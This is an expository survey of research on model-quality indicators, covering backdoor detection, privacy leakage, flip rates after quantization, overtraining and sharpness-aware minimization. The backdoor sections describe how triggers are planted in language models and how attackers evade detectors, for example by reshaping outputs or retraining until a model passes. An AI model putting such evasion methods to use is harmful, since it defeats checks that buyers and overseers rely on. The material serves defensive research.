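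The best way to analyze weights also depends on how the suspect models were initialized. A network's hidden units can change places without affecting its output, so the same position in two networks may hold unrelated weights. Networks fine-tuned from a common pretrained model mostly keep their units in place, so their weights can be compared directly. To handle networks trained from different random weights, whose units don't line up, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers trained from random weights, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.81 on vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained models, because it discarded useful information about position. A user would therefore need to know something about a model's history to decide whether to sort.

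Some detectors also worked in settings other than the ones they were developed on. The method for game agents was developed on boards with a regular line of lava, and it reached an AUC of 0.98 on boards with randomly placed lava without further tuning. But Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique for one type of data, such as images, often fails on another, such as text, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt it.

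Two teams scored 1.00 on language models in the 2024 round, but that is weak evidence against this caution because the round had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoor in five would still find all six about a quarter of the time.

The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase with a fixed reply, and fine-tuning had repeated these word sequences so often that the models completed them from the first word. Given "mercury", one model continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. A detector called BAIT uses this effect to look for the reply instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, then checks whether the model continues with the same text at high probability regardless of the prompt.

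BAIT, unchanged, also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round. In a larger test on 125 language models, most of which its developers had fine-tuned themselves, its average AUC was 0.98. But the search depends on the reply having fixed wording. The TrojAI team later built backdoors that made a model answer a question normally and then advertise a fictional product, in words that varied with the question. These would probably be harder for BAIT to find. Reese and colleagues still consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

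### Which models leak their training data

Privacy leaks test indicators differently from planted backdoors because they can result from ordinary training. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) consider secure research centres that hold sensitive records. Before a trained model can leave such a centre, its owners must show that it does not reveal information about individuals. The strongest attacks for checking this require a lot of computation, so an indicator that requires little could help decide which models to examine first.

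Preen and Smith used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) as their ground truth. The tester trains many extra models, some with a given record and some without it, and compares their losses on that record. Suppose the loss averages 0.2 when the record was in the training data and 1.0 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. If the losses are normally distributed, a loss of 0.3 on the model under examination is about 14 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not, so the tester would guess that it was.

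Preen and Smith trained 44 simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 numerical features. The networks differed in width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. Each attack used 64 extra models.

They called a network high-risk if the attack correctly identified more than 1.5% of training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records as training records. With 10,000 records of each kind, the attacker would identify more than 150 training records and wrongly flag 10 others. Guessing with the same rate of false flags would identify only about 10 training records.

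The table shows how well each indicator separated the high-risk networks from the rest. The log α-norm combines the power-law exponent α with the overall size of the weights.

| Indicator | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Log α-norm | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Power-law exponent α | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Generalization gap | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Stable rank | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Log α-norm and generalization gap combined | 0.77 | 0.77 |

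The first two indicators were moderately useful on both datasets, but the study included too few networks to show which of the two is better. With 44 networks, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.75 would run from about 0.60 to 0.90, even if exactly half the networks were high-risk.

The AUC of 0.29 means that a randomly chosen high-risk network had a higher stable rank than a randomly chosen safer one only 29% of the time. High-risk networks on Volkert tended to have a lower stable rank, and reversing the rule would give an AUC of 0.71. But a developer who had learned from the image networks to treat a high stable rank as a sign of high risk would have done worse than guessing on this tabular dataset.

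The generalization gap's score of 0.79 may have the same problem. On Volkert, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.34 with the share of training records identified, so networks with smaller gaps tended to leak more. Preen and Smith do not state which direction they counted as riskier, but the score is consistent with counting a smaller gap as riskier. A developer who relied on the usual expectation that overfitted networks leak more would have had an AUC of about 0.21. By contrast, lower values of α and the log α-norm went with more leakage on both datasets.

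This direction is a problem for developers because the theory behind α associates smaller exponents with better generalization, at least down to about 2. A low α could therefore suggest both better accuracy and weaker privacy.

The results also depend on how one measures leakage. Preen and Smith also calculated the attack's AUC for telling training records from other records. Stable rank had a correlation of 0.87 with this broader measure on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Volkert. For the same Volkert networks, its correlation with the share of records identified at the strict 0.1% threshold was −0.44. On Volkert, a higher stable rank would therefore suggest more overall leakage but fewer records that an attacker can identify with confidence.

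Differences in network capacity may explain even the strong correlations. Preen and Smith think stable rank mainly reflected capacity, since larger weight matrices naturally have higher stable rank. They did not compare stable rank with the number of parameters, which might have predicted leakage just as well. Test accuracy also correlated with the broader measure of leakage, at 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on Volkert, so the more accurate networks tended to leak more.

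### Combining two signals

Combining indicators helped most in explaining the attack's AUC. On CIFAR-10, the generalization gap alone explained 43% of the variation in AUC, the logarithm of stable rank alone 68%, and the two together 82%. On Volkert, the figures were 38%, 32% and 62%. For the share of records identified at the strict threshold, the gap and the log α-norm together explained only 19% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 16% on Volkert, after a logarithmic transformation.

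The combination scored 0.77 on both datasets at identifying high-risk networks, slightly below the best single indicator on each. Its appeal is consistency, because the best single indicator differed between the datasets. However, Preen and Smith fitted the combination separately to each dataset and scored it on the same 44 networks, so it could use whichever direction suited that dataset. They did not test whether a combination fitted to one dataset would work on the other. Until someone tests this, a research centre would have to run the computationally demanding attack on a set of its own models before it could rely on the indicators.

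The ground truth is less certain here than in TrojAI, whose team knew which models had backdoors because they had planted them. LiRA only estimates how much a strong attack can reveal, so a network that resists it may still leak information to a better attack. Preen and Smith also tested only one type of network, so their results may not apply to transformers or to the convolutional networks normally used for images.

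### Flaws that nobody planted

TrojAI's labels have a different limitation: they record only whether someone planted a trigger. A model can also learn a shortcut on its own, such as recognizing cows by the grass, and an attacker could exploit it much like a planted trigger. If a detector flags a model that has only such a shortcut, the benchmark counts a false alarm, although the warning might be useful to a buyer.

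Some detectors therefore include a step to ignore natural triggers. One method, Ex-Ray, compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they are similar, it treats the trigger as natural and does not report a backdoor. This raised the accuracy of several detectors but also removed warnings about weaknesses that may be real. Natural and planted triggers can be hard to tell apart. In object detectors, patches that exploit natural weaknesses can succeed more than half the time, and reconstructions of planted triggers often succeed only 50–70% of the time.

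Reese and colleagues say that some of the programme's methods can also help find natural flaws. This seems more plausible for trigger search, which depends on the model's behaviour, than for a classifier that has learned the traces left by particular ways of planting a backdoor. A high score on planted flaws is not evidence for or against a method's ability to find natural ones.

### Attackers who know the detector

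The people who built TrojAI's models were testing detectors, not trying to defeat them as a real attacker would. One of the programme's own teams showed that detectors can be defeated. Trigger search works partly because a model's output often changes gradually as a patch comes to resemble the trigger, so the search can improve its guess step by step. The team developed a training method called GRASP that reshapes the output around the trigger and removes much of this guidance. The backdoor still worked, but searches that rely on gradual improvement failed to find it.

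An attacker can also use adversarial training, or training the model on inputs altered to cause mistakes. Mirzaei and colleagues found that existing detectors did much worse on backdoored models that had been trained this way. They also note that classifiers trained on examples of known attacks tend to fail on new ones.

They propose an indicator, TRODO, that does not depend on a particular trigger. It uses images that do not belong to the model's task, such as heavily distorted photographs. For each image x, the program records the model's confidence c(x) in its top answer, then finds a slightly altered image x* that raises this confidence as far as possible. The indicator is the average increase:

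S = average of [c(x*) − c(x)].

The idea is that a backdoor leaves regions where the model is confident about inputs unlike its training data, so a small change can move an image into one of them. Mirzaei and colleagues choose the size of the change so that a clean comparison model's average confidence reaches 0.5. With ten classes, confidence on such images starts at about 0.1, so S for the clean model is about 0.4. A model with a clearly higher S is suspect.

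TRODO classified 79.4% of models correctly without any of their training data, and 90.7% with a small number of clean examples. Both figures come from tests on known attacks, and an attacker who knew about TRODO could try to train a model that keeps S low. Attackers can also run a public detector on a model before releasing it, and keep changing the model until it passes. Theoretical work suggests that, under common cryptographic assumptions, someone could plant backdoors that no practical test would find.

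## Indicators for compressed and further-trained language models

An open language model usually changes after its developers have tested it, because users quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to save memory) or fine-tune it for a new task. Benchmark scores may not show the damage these changes do. They also may not show a weakness in the original model, because longer pretraining may raise its scores while making it easier to damage later.

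### Flips

A compressed model can match the original's accuracy even when many of its answers differ. For example, if both models get 600 of 1,000 questions right, but compression made 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, 12% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these switches flips. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting these would raise their flip rates on multiple-choice tests by 20–40%.

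Dutta and colleagues compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Across seven benchmarks, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by no more than 2%, but flip rates reached 13.6%. Only the mildest scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused a negligible number of flips. Harder tests had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

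A flip rate requires questions with known answers. The KL divergence from the original model does not. For a single token it is

KL = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability that the original gives to each possible next token, q is the probability that the compressed copy gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Dutta and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of the answer options, and on MMLU its rank correlation with the flip rate was 0.981.

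### From divergence to changed tokens

Reports on compressed models often give a KL value, but a user cannot tell from a KL of 0.04 how many answers changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined the relation between KL and flips in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Felicio used the term "flip" slightly differently, counting one whenever the original and the copy, given the same preceding text, had different most probable next tokens, whether or not either was right.

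For any one model and type of text, flips grew roughly as the square root of KL. An alteration of size ε that shifts a model's token scores changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, while KL grows in proportion to ε² because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. To halve the number of flips, a developer therefore has to cut KL to about a quarter. Nine kinds of alteration, including rounding, deleting weights and adding random noise, followed nearly the same curve.

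The multiplier in this relation varied between models and types of text, from 0.130 to 0.565. A KL of 0.04, whose square root is 0.2, could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of tokens changed. Most of the variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the root. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 on every one of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 0.25 on four tokens and zero on the rest. Both average 0.01, but the square roots average 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the first should have about five times as many changed tokens.

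Total variation avoids the problem. For one token, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the copy gives them 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09, the total variation is 0.06. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. This relationship is empirical. Felicio also proved an upper limit on flips for a given total variation, but the copies typically had only 16% of the flips it allows.

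The choice of measure matters most when comparing results from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the pairs spanned different models and texts, KL was lower for the copy with more flips in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Within one model and one text, this almost never happened with KL.

To test the relation on another domain, Felicio recorded five predictions and then collected Python code from eight of the models. Flips again grew roughly as the square root of KL and were 0.98 to 1.05 times the total variation in all eight models. The other three predictions, which concerned KL, each failed for at least half the models. In a later test on three new models, the ratio of flips to total variation on code fell to 0.91 for one model.

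The relation may also fail for some kinds of compression. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between named options. Total variation tracked the number of changed decisions when they rounded the weights, but not when they deleted whole layers.

### Lost knowledge or a different guess

A flip can reflect lost knowledge or only a different random guess. Suppose the original model answers 320 four-option questions at random, and the copy does the same independently. On each question, the chance that the original is right and the copy wrong is ¼ × ¾, or 3/16, and the reverse is equally likely. On average, this gives 60 newly wrong answers and 60 newly right ones. Random guessing could therefore explain the whole 12% flip rate in the earlier example without any loss of knowledge.

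Dutta and colleagues found that flips are concentrated on questions where the original model had a small margin, which is the difference in probability between its first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Four-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If about half of those 53 changed to the correct option, the gains would nearly cancel the losses. A random switch to one of the other three options would be correct a third of the time, but the correct option is often the model's second choice.

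The margin can therefore help separate the two kinds of flip. In Khan and Tiwari's model, it predicted which decisions would change under four-bit rounding with an AUC of 0.91. The same rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on questions like those in the training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The original model was close to chance on the public questions, so many of those changes probably replaced one guess with another rather than revealing a serious hidden weakness. Rerunning the original model with different batch sizes or a different order changed none of 2,294 decisions, so numerical noise did not cause the flips.

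Flips also limit how precisely a tester can compare accuracies. If each of 120 flips were equally likely to go either way, the difference between losses and gains would have a standard deviation of √120, or about 11 questions. A drop of ten correct answers in 1,000 questions could then easily be due to chance. With 20 flips, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, and the same drop would be fairly good evidence of harm.

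Some users need the copy to match the original even on guesses, for example because they have already checked and approved the original's answers. For everyone else, the flip rate does not show how much harm the changes do. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by two methods that gave the same KL on school mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. But one method reduced accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

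Dutta and colleagues' main evidence of harm comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, which they scored using GPT-4. Compressed models with many flips scored significantly worse than the originals. However, heavier compression would cause both more flips and worse writing, so a developer who already knows how heavily a model was compressed may learn little more from its flip rate.

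### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

A common rule from 2022 is to pretrain on about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now go far beyond it because benchmark scores keep rising with more training. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects later training, using OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of pretraining.

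Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints with more pretraining always did better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. Its performance matched that of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

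The later checkpoints also came from a stage of pretraining with a lower learning rate, which could have caused the difference. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as mathematics and code, and measured perplexity on the kind of web text used in pretraining. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the damage to perplexity grew with the amount of pretraining. At high enough rates, the damage eventually outweighed the benefit of more pretraining, so the models with the most pretraining ended up worse than those with less.

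Random changes to the weights had the same effect. For a given amount of added noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with pretraining. This sensitivity, which is closely related to sharpness, could serve as a warning sign because a developer can measure it before choosing a fine-tuning task. But it also grew early in pretraining, when extra pretraining still helped, so a rising value does not mean pretraining has gone on too long. Perplexity after adding noise has a turning point, but it comes earlier when the noise is larger. To use it, the developer would need to know how much noise corresponds to the planned fine-tuning.

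Springer and colleagues explain the turning point with a linear network of two layers, each a d × d matrix, that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². If every weight then receives noise with standard deviation γ, the new feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the error. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added error is 0.5σ. A feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and adds 1, so learning it reduces the error overall. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers it by 0.09 and adds 0.15, so learning it increases the error overall. Long training mostly adds weak features like the second one.

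### The role of the learning rate

A smaller fine-tuning learning rate changes the weights less and so does less damage, but it can leave the model worse at the new task. Springer and colleagues tested this trade-off on their 30-million-parameter model by choosing the rate that worked best on each of six new tasks. After long enough pretraining, perplexity on web text still worsened for four of the tasks, and performance on the new task worsened for two. Neither measure worsens if the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining continues.

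Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each. Among copies that fitted the new data equally well, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, so the difference does not come only from how well they learned the new task.

Rofin and colleagues argue that overtraining results from lowering the learning rate during pretraining, not from the number of tokens alone. Their clearest case is SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. The model's sensitivity to random weight changes was flat while the rate was constant, then rose sharply as the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

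The damage from quantization follows a similar pattern. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open models. In SmolLM3, the relative rise in loss from quantization stayed fairly constant for about 10 trillion tokens of training, then jumped when the learning rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on budgets from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and the final quantization errors were similar. They conclude that the effect earlier researchers attributed to data size came mostly from the learning rate.

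This does not fully explain the results of Springer and colleagues, whose small models all finished with a learning rate of zero but still became more sensitive with more tokens. One possible reason is that they lowered the rate gradually throughout each run instead of only at the end. Another is the amount of data, since their 30-million-parameter model trained on up to 4,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 600 for the 160-million-parameter model. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 70-million-parameter model, and its quantization error still grew slowly with more data even when they lowered the rate only at the end, so both explanations may be partly right.

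Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the learning rate more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several learning-rate schedules, then fine-tuned each at a wide range of rates. The table compares the models pretrained at a constant rate with the best of those whose rate fell, in points of average benchmark score.

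| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |

A developer who chose between schedules by the models' scores before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong one in both cases, although 0.3 points is a small difference. The models with a constant rate were also less sharp.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) also report growing sensitivity in conventionally trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They compared many fine-tuning runs for each checkpoint and kept the one that forgot least while still reaching a set loss on the new task. Even then, for three of five datasets, the 60-million-parameter models eventually became more fragile as their pretraining loss improved. Springer and two of his coauthors also worked on this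 study, so it is not a fully independent replication. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) separately reports that longer pretraining sometimes made the result of fine-tuning less stable in BERT-type and OLMo models.

The fine-tuning method matters too. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returns to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and compares an abrupt switch to the new data with two gentler methods. One gradually shifts from the pretraining objective to the new one, and the other keeps some pretraining text in the mix throughout. Both reduced the damage from overtraining, so a sensitive checkpoint may still be a good choice. Because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, a developer with several checkpoints can fine-tune each with the intended method and compare the results.

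### RankMe and the phases of pretraining

Loss falls fairly smoothly during pretraining, but the internal features change less evenly. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked these changes in checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They fed each model many passages of text, recorded its final-layer features at each passage's last token, and calculated how much the features varied along each principal axis.

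RankMe is an estimate of how many directions the features use. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along axis i,

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 4. If their shares of the variance are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, RankMe falls to about 1.8. The participation ratio for the same shares is about 1.4, because it gives less weight to directions with little variance.

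The eigenvalue decay measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the variances shrink from largest to smallest. It is the exponent α in σᵢ ∝ i^(−α), where σᵢ is the i-th largest variance. With an exponent of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with an exponent of 2 it has a hundredth. A larger α-ReQ means more concentrated features and usually goes with a lower RankMe. By contrast, a smaller exponent α for a weight spectrum means that the largest eigenvalues dominate more.

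Li and colleagues found three phases in both families:

- **Warmup.** The features quickly collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text.
- **Expansion.** RankMe grew two- to threefold.
- **Compression.** Variance became concentrated in the leading directions again, and RankMe fell.

To interpret the phases, they compared Pythia models with a simple lookup model, which predicts the next token from what followed the longest matching phrase in the training data. Nearly 90% of the matching phrases were five tokens or shorter, so agreement with the lookup model mainly indicates memorization of short phrases. Agreement rose during the expansion phase and peaked near its end. Accuracy on trivia questions improved mostly during the compression phase, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both.

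These are associations with the stage of training, and many other things change at the same time. RankMe falls, rises and falls again, so the same value can occur at different stages, and a single reading cannot show how far a model has developed. The largest OLMo model tracked, with 7 billion parameters, went through further expansion and compression late in training.

Directions with little variance can also matter. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from that model's features, its accuracy on SciQ fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%, and keeping the top 50 gave 30.8%. The low-variance directions, which contribute least to RankMe, therefore held most of what the model needed for this test.

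The measures kept changing after pretraining. In models with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences expanded the features. Li and colleagues associate this expansion with better results on data like the fine-tuning data and worse results elsewhere. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers compressed the features, and the models earned more reward but gave less varied answers. Neither expansion nor compression is a warning sign on its own, since compression accompanied better trivia answers during pretraining and less varied answers afterwards.

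### When measures rank models differently

Different measures of robustness can rank the same models differently. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the input text of four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models, leaving their weights unchanged. They measured how much each model's loss rose, how much its written output changed, and how its internal features shifted.

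The table compares the GPT-2 and Qwen families when 30% of the text was altered. Each figure is the average effect on the GPT-2 models minus the average effect on the Qwen models, so a negative figure means GPT-2 was less affected. Changes in output are measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Alteration | Difference in rise in loss | Difference in change of output |
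|---|---|---|
| Random characters | −0.70 | 0.048 |
| Random tokens | −0.86 | 0.008 |
| Random words | −0.14 | 0.018 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.30 | 0.071 |

When Chan and colleagues replaced random characters, GPT-2 was the more robust model family when measured by loss but the less robust when measured by output. The families ranked the same on both measures only under shuffling. Chan and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the models' internal features, a local count of directions based on the distances between neighbouring points. Random tokens and words changed this dimension more in GPT-2, even though its loss rose less.

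How a measure is calculated can also reverse the ranking of models. With 5% random tokens, the average loss of the GPT-2 models was 0.438 higher than that of the Qwen models. But it was already 0.592 higher on clean text, so the random tokens raised the GPT-2 models' loss by less than the Qwen models'. Even this adjusted comparison is rough, because the two families tokenize text differently and the two groups contain different mixes of model sizes.

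Chan and colleagues did not measure RankMe, so their results do not contradict the three phases. Their results are a reason to check a change in internal geometry against the specific failure that matters before treating it as a measure of robustness.

### Evidence from larger models

The evidence on compression covers the widest range of model sizes. Felicio's models ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually had fewer flips. Four-bit quantization still flipped 3–8% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the link between a falling learning rate and quantization damage in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

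The evidence on fine-tuning after long pretraining comes mostly from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Yano and colleagues' results with 8-billion-parameter models suggest that the learning rate schedule still affects fine-tuning at that size, but they are not evidence that more tokens do harm.

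Li and colleagues tracked internal geometry through pretraining in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model Chan and colleagues studied had about 1.5 billion. Companies that sell the most capable models generally keep the weights and intermediate checkpoints private, so outsiders cannot check those models for the three phases or test their sensitivity to weight noise.

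## Experiments that use an indicator to steer training

If sharper networks tend to make more errors, a developer might change the training procedure to produce flatter ones. This may not reduce errors, because some training setting could be causing both the sharpness and the errors. To find out, researchers deliberately change the indicator, in this case sharpness, and measure the errors separately.

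Neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly the same features, often accompanies good generalization. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that prevented collapse in a network trained on CIFAR-10, but the network generalized just as well.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced a method that trains for low sharpness directly. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by minimizing

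max L(w + ε), over all changes ε of size at most ρ.

Finding the exact maximum at every update would take too long, so SAM approximates it. For each batch of training examples, the program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. It moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. It computes the gradient at this new point.
4. It goes back to w and takes an ordinary downhill step, using the gradient from step 3.

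Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), which curves ten times as strongly along w₂ as along w₁, and the weights are (4, 0.3). The gradient is (4, 3), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.5, the uphill move is (0.4, 0.3) and leads to (4.4, 0.6), where the gradient is (4.4, 6). The gradient has grown by 10% along w₁ and doubled along w₂, so SAM reacts more strongly to the more sharply curved direction. At a learning rate of 0.05, it moves the weights to (3.78, 0), whereas ordinary gradient descent would move them to (3.8, 0.15).

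Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs on the CIFAR datasets and kept its better result. SAM reduced the error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, it reduced the error of ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%. Extra computation does not explain the ImageNet gain, since the error was 18.5% after 200 epochs of SAM and 20.9% after 400 epochs of ordinary training.

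The gains were largest when some training labels were wrong. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a small ResNet reached 68.8% accuracy on clean test images with ordinary training, 90.0% with mixup and 93.4% with SAM.

SAM also made networks flatter, as intended. In one WideResNet, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. But two of Foret and colleagues' results suggest that flatness was not the whole reason for the gains. First, adding the terms that SAM leaves out made performance worse in an initial experiment, even though they should bring SAM closer to the true gradient of its objective. Second, SAM worked better when small groups of examples each had their own uphill move. If the benefit came only from the flatness of the average training loss, one move shared by many examples should have worked at least as well.

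### Flat networks that memorize

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the explanation on a problem small enough to analyze exactly. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks trained on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

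A two-layer network can fit these examples by giving each one its own hidden unit, active only for that example. Such a network outputs 0 for every new input. Another network uses four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is right on every input. Wen and colleagues proved that, if the hidden units have biases (constants added to their inputs), both networks can be as flat as any network that fits the data. Their formula gives a Hessian trace of about 22.3 for each. Sharpness therefore cannot distinguish memorizing the examples from learning the rule.

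The results changed with small alterations to the network:

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalized much worse. In the network with layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs for each input, SAM generalized almost perfectly, even though flat memorizing solutions also exist there. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to the better solution, and Wen and colleagues do not know what.

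The results come from tiny networks on an artificial problem, so they do not cast doubt on SAM's gains on ImageNet. However, they mean that a developer cannot assume that reducing sharpness in another way would produce the same gains.

### Later tests of flatness

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), which examined mostly transformers, found that sharpness was related less to generalization than to training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on out-of-distribution data. This correlation does not prove that SAM would harm out-of-distribution performance, but a developer who uses SAM to prepare a model for unfamiliar data should test the trained model on such data.

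*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) confirms that SAM finds wider minima and modestly improves test accuracy, but argues that this improvement is fundamentally different from the one that comes with more training data. Watts and colleagues claim that sharpness-aware pretraining reduces forgetting in language models, a benefit that would not show up in the pretraining loss.

Han and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions. The penalty delayed generalization in ResNets on CIFAR-10, vision transformers on ImageNet and language models that classify the sentiment of sentences. Han and colleagues conclude that flatness may be necessary for generalization.

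However, their penalty changes more than flatness. For each example, it uses the quantity

B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σp²),

where W is the last layer's weights, h the features and p the predicted probabilities. Training can increase B by enlarging the weights or the features, or by making the predictions less confident. Any of these might delay generalization by itself.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* identifies another problem with training on B, caused by the last-layer shifts that change a flatness measure but not the predictions. In a classifier with one feature and three classes, shifting the weights from 1, 0 and −1 to 2, 1 and 0 raises ‖W‖² from 2 to 5. The part of the penalty's gradient that acts through the model's confidence is proportional to ‖W‖², so it becomes 2.5 times as strong. Two networks that make the same predictions can therefore make different ones after one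 training step.

The paper compared such pairs in 45 one-step tests, using much larger shifts. The networks diverged under the original penalty but stayed together under a version that first subtracts the average weight vector. In long runs on CIFAR-10, the intervention substantially and reversibly suppressed generalization. The evidence was less consistent for the more specific claim that networks memorize the training data first and generalize much later.

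### Learning rates and pruning from the weight spectrum

A developer can also use an indicator to decide where to intervene, without making it part of the training objective. In the theory of heavy tails, a layer with an unusually large power-law exponent α may be under-trained. Wilson and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2023), who used spectral measures to guide training layer by layer, and Lu and colleagues (2024), who used them to guide pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. For example, if one layer has an exponent of 5 and another has an exponent of 2.5, a developer might raise the learning rate only in the first layer or, when pruning, delete more weights from the first than from the second.

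To show that the spectrum is responsible for a gain, an experiment needs two comparisons. One is with a single, well-tuned learning rate or pruning level for the whole network. The other is with the same layer settings shuffled randomly among the layers. If the shuffled settings do equally well, using the exponents to assign them did not contribute to the gain.

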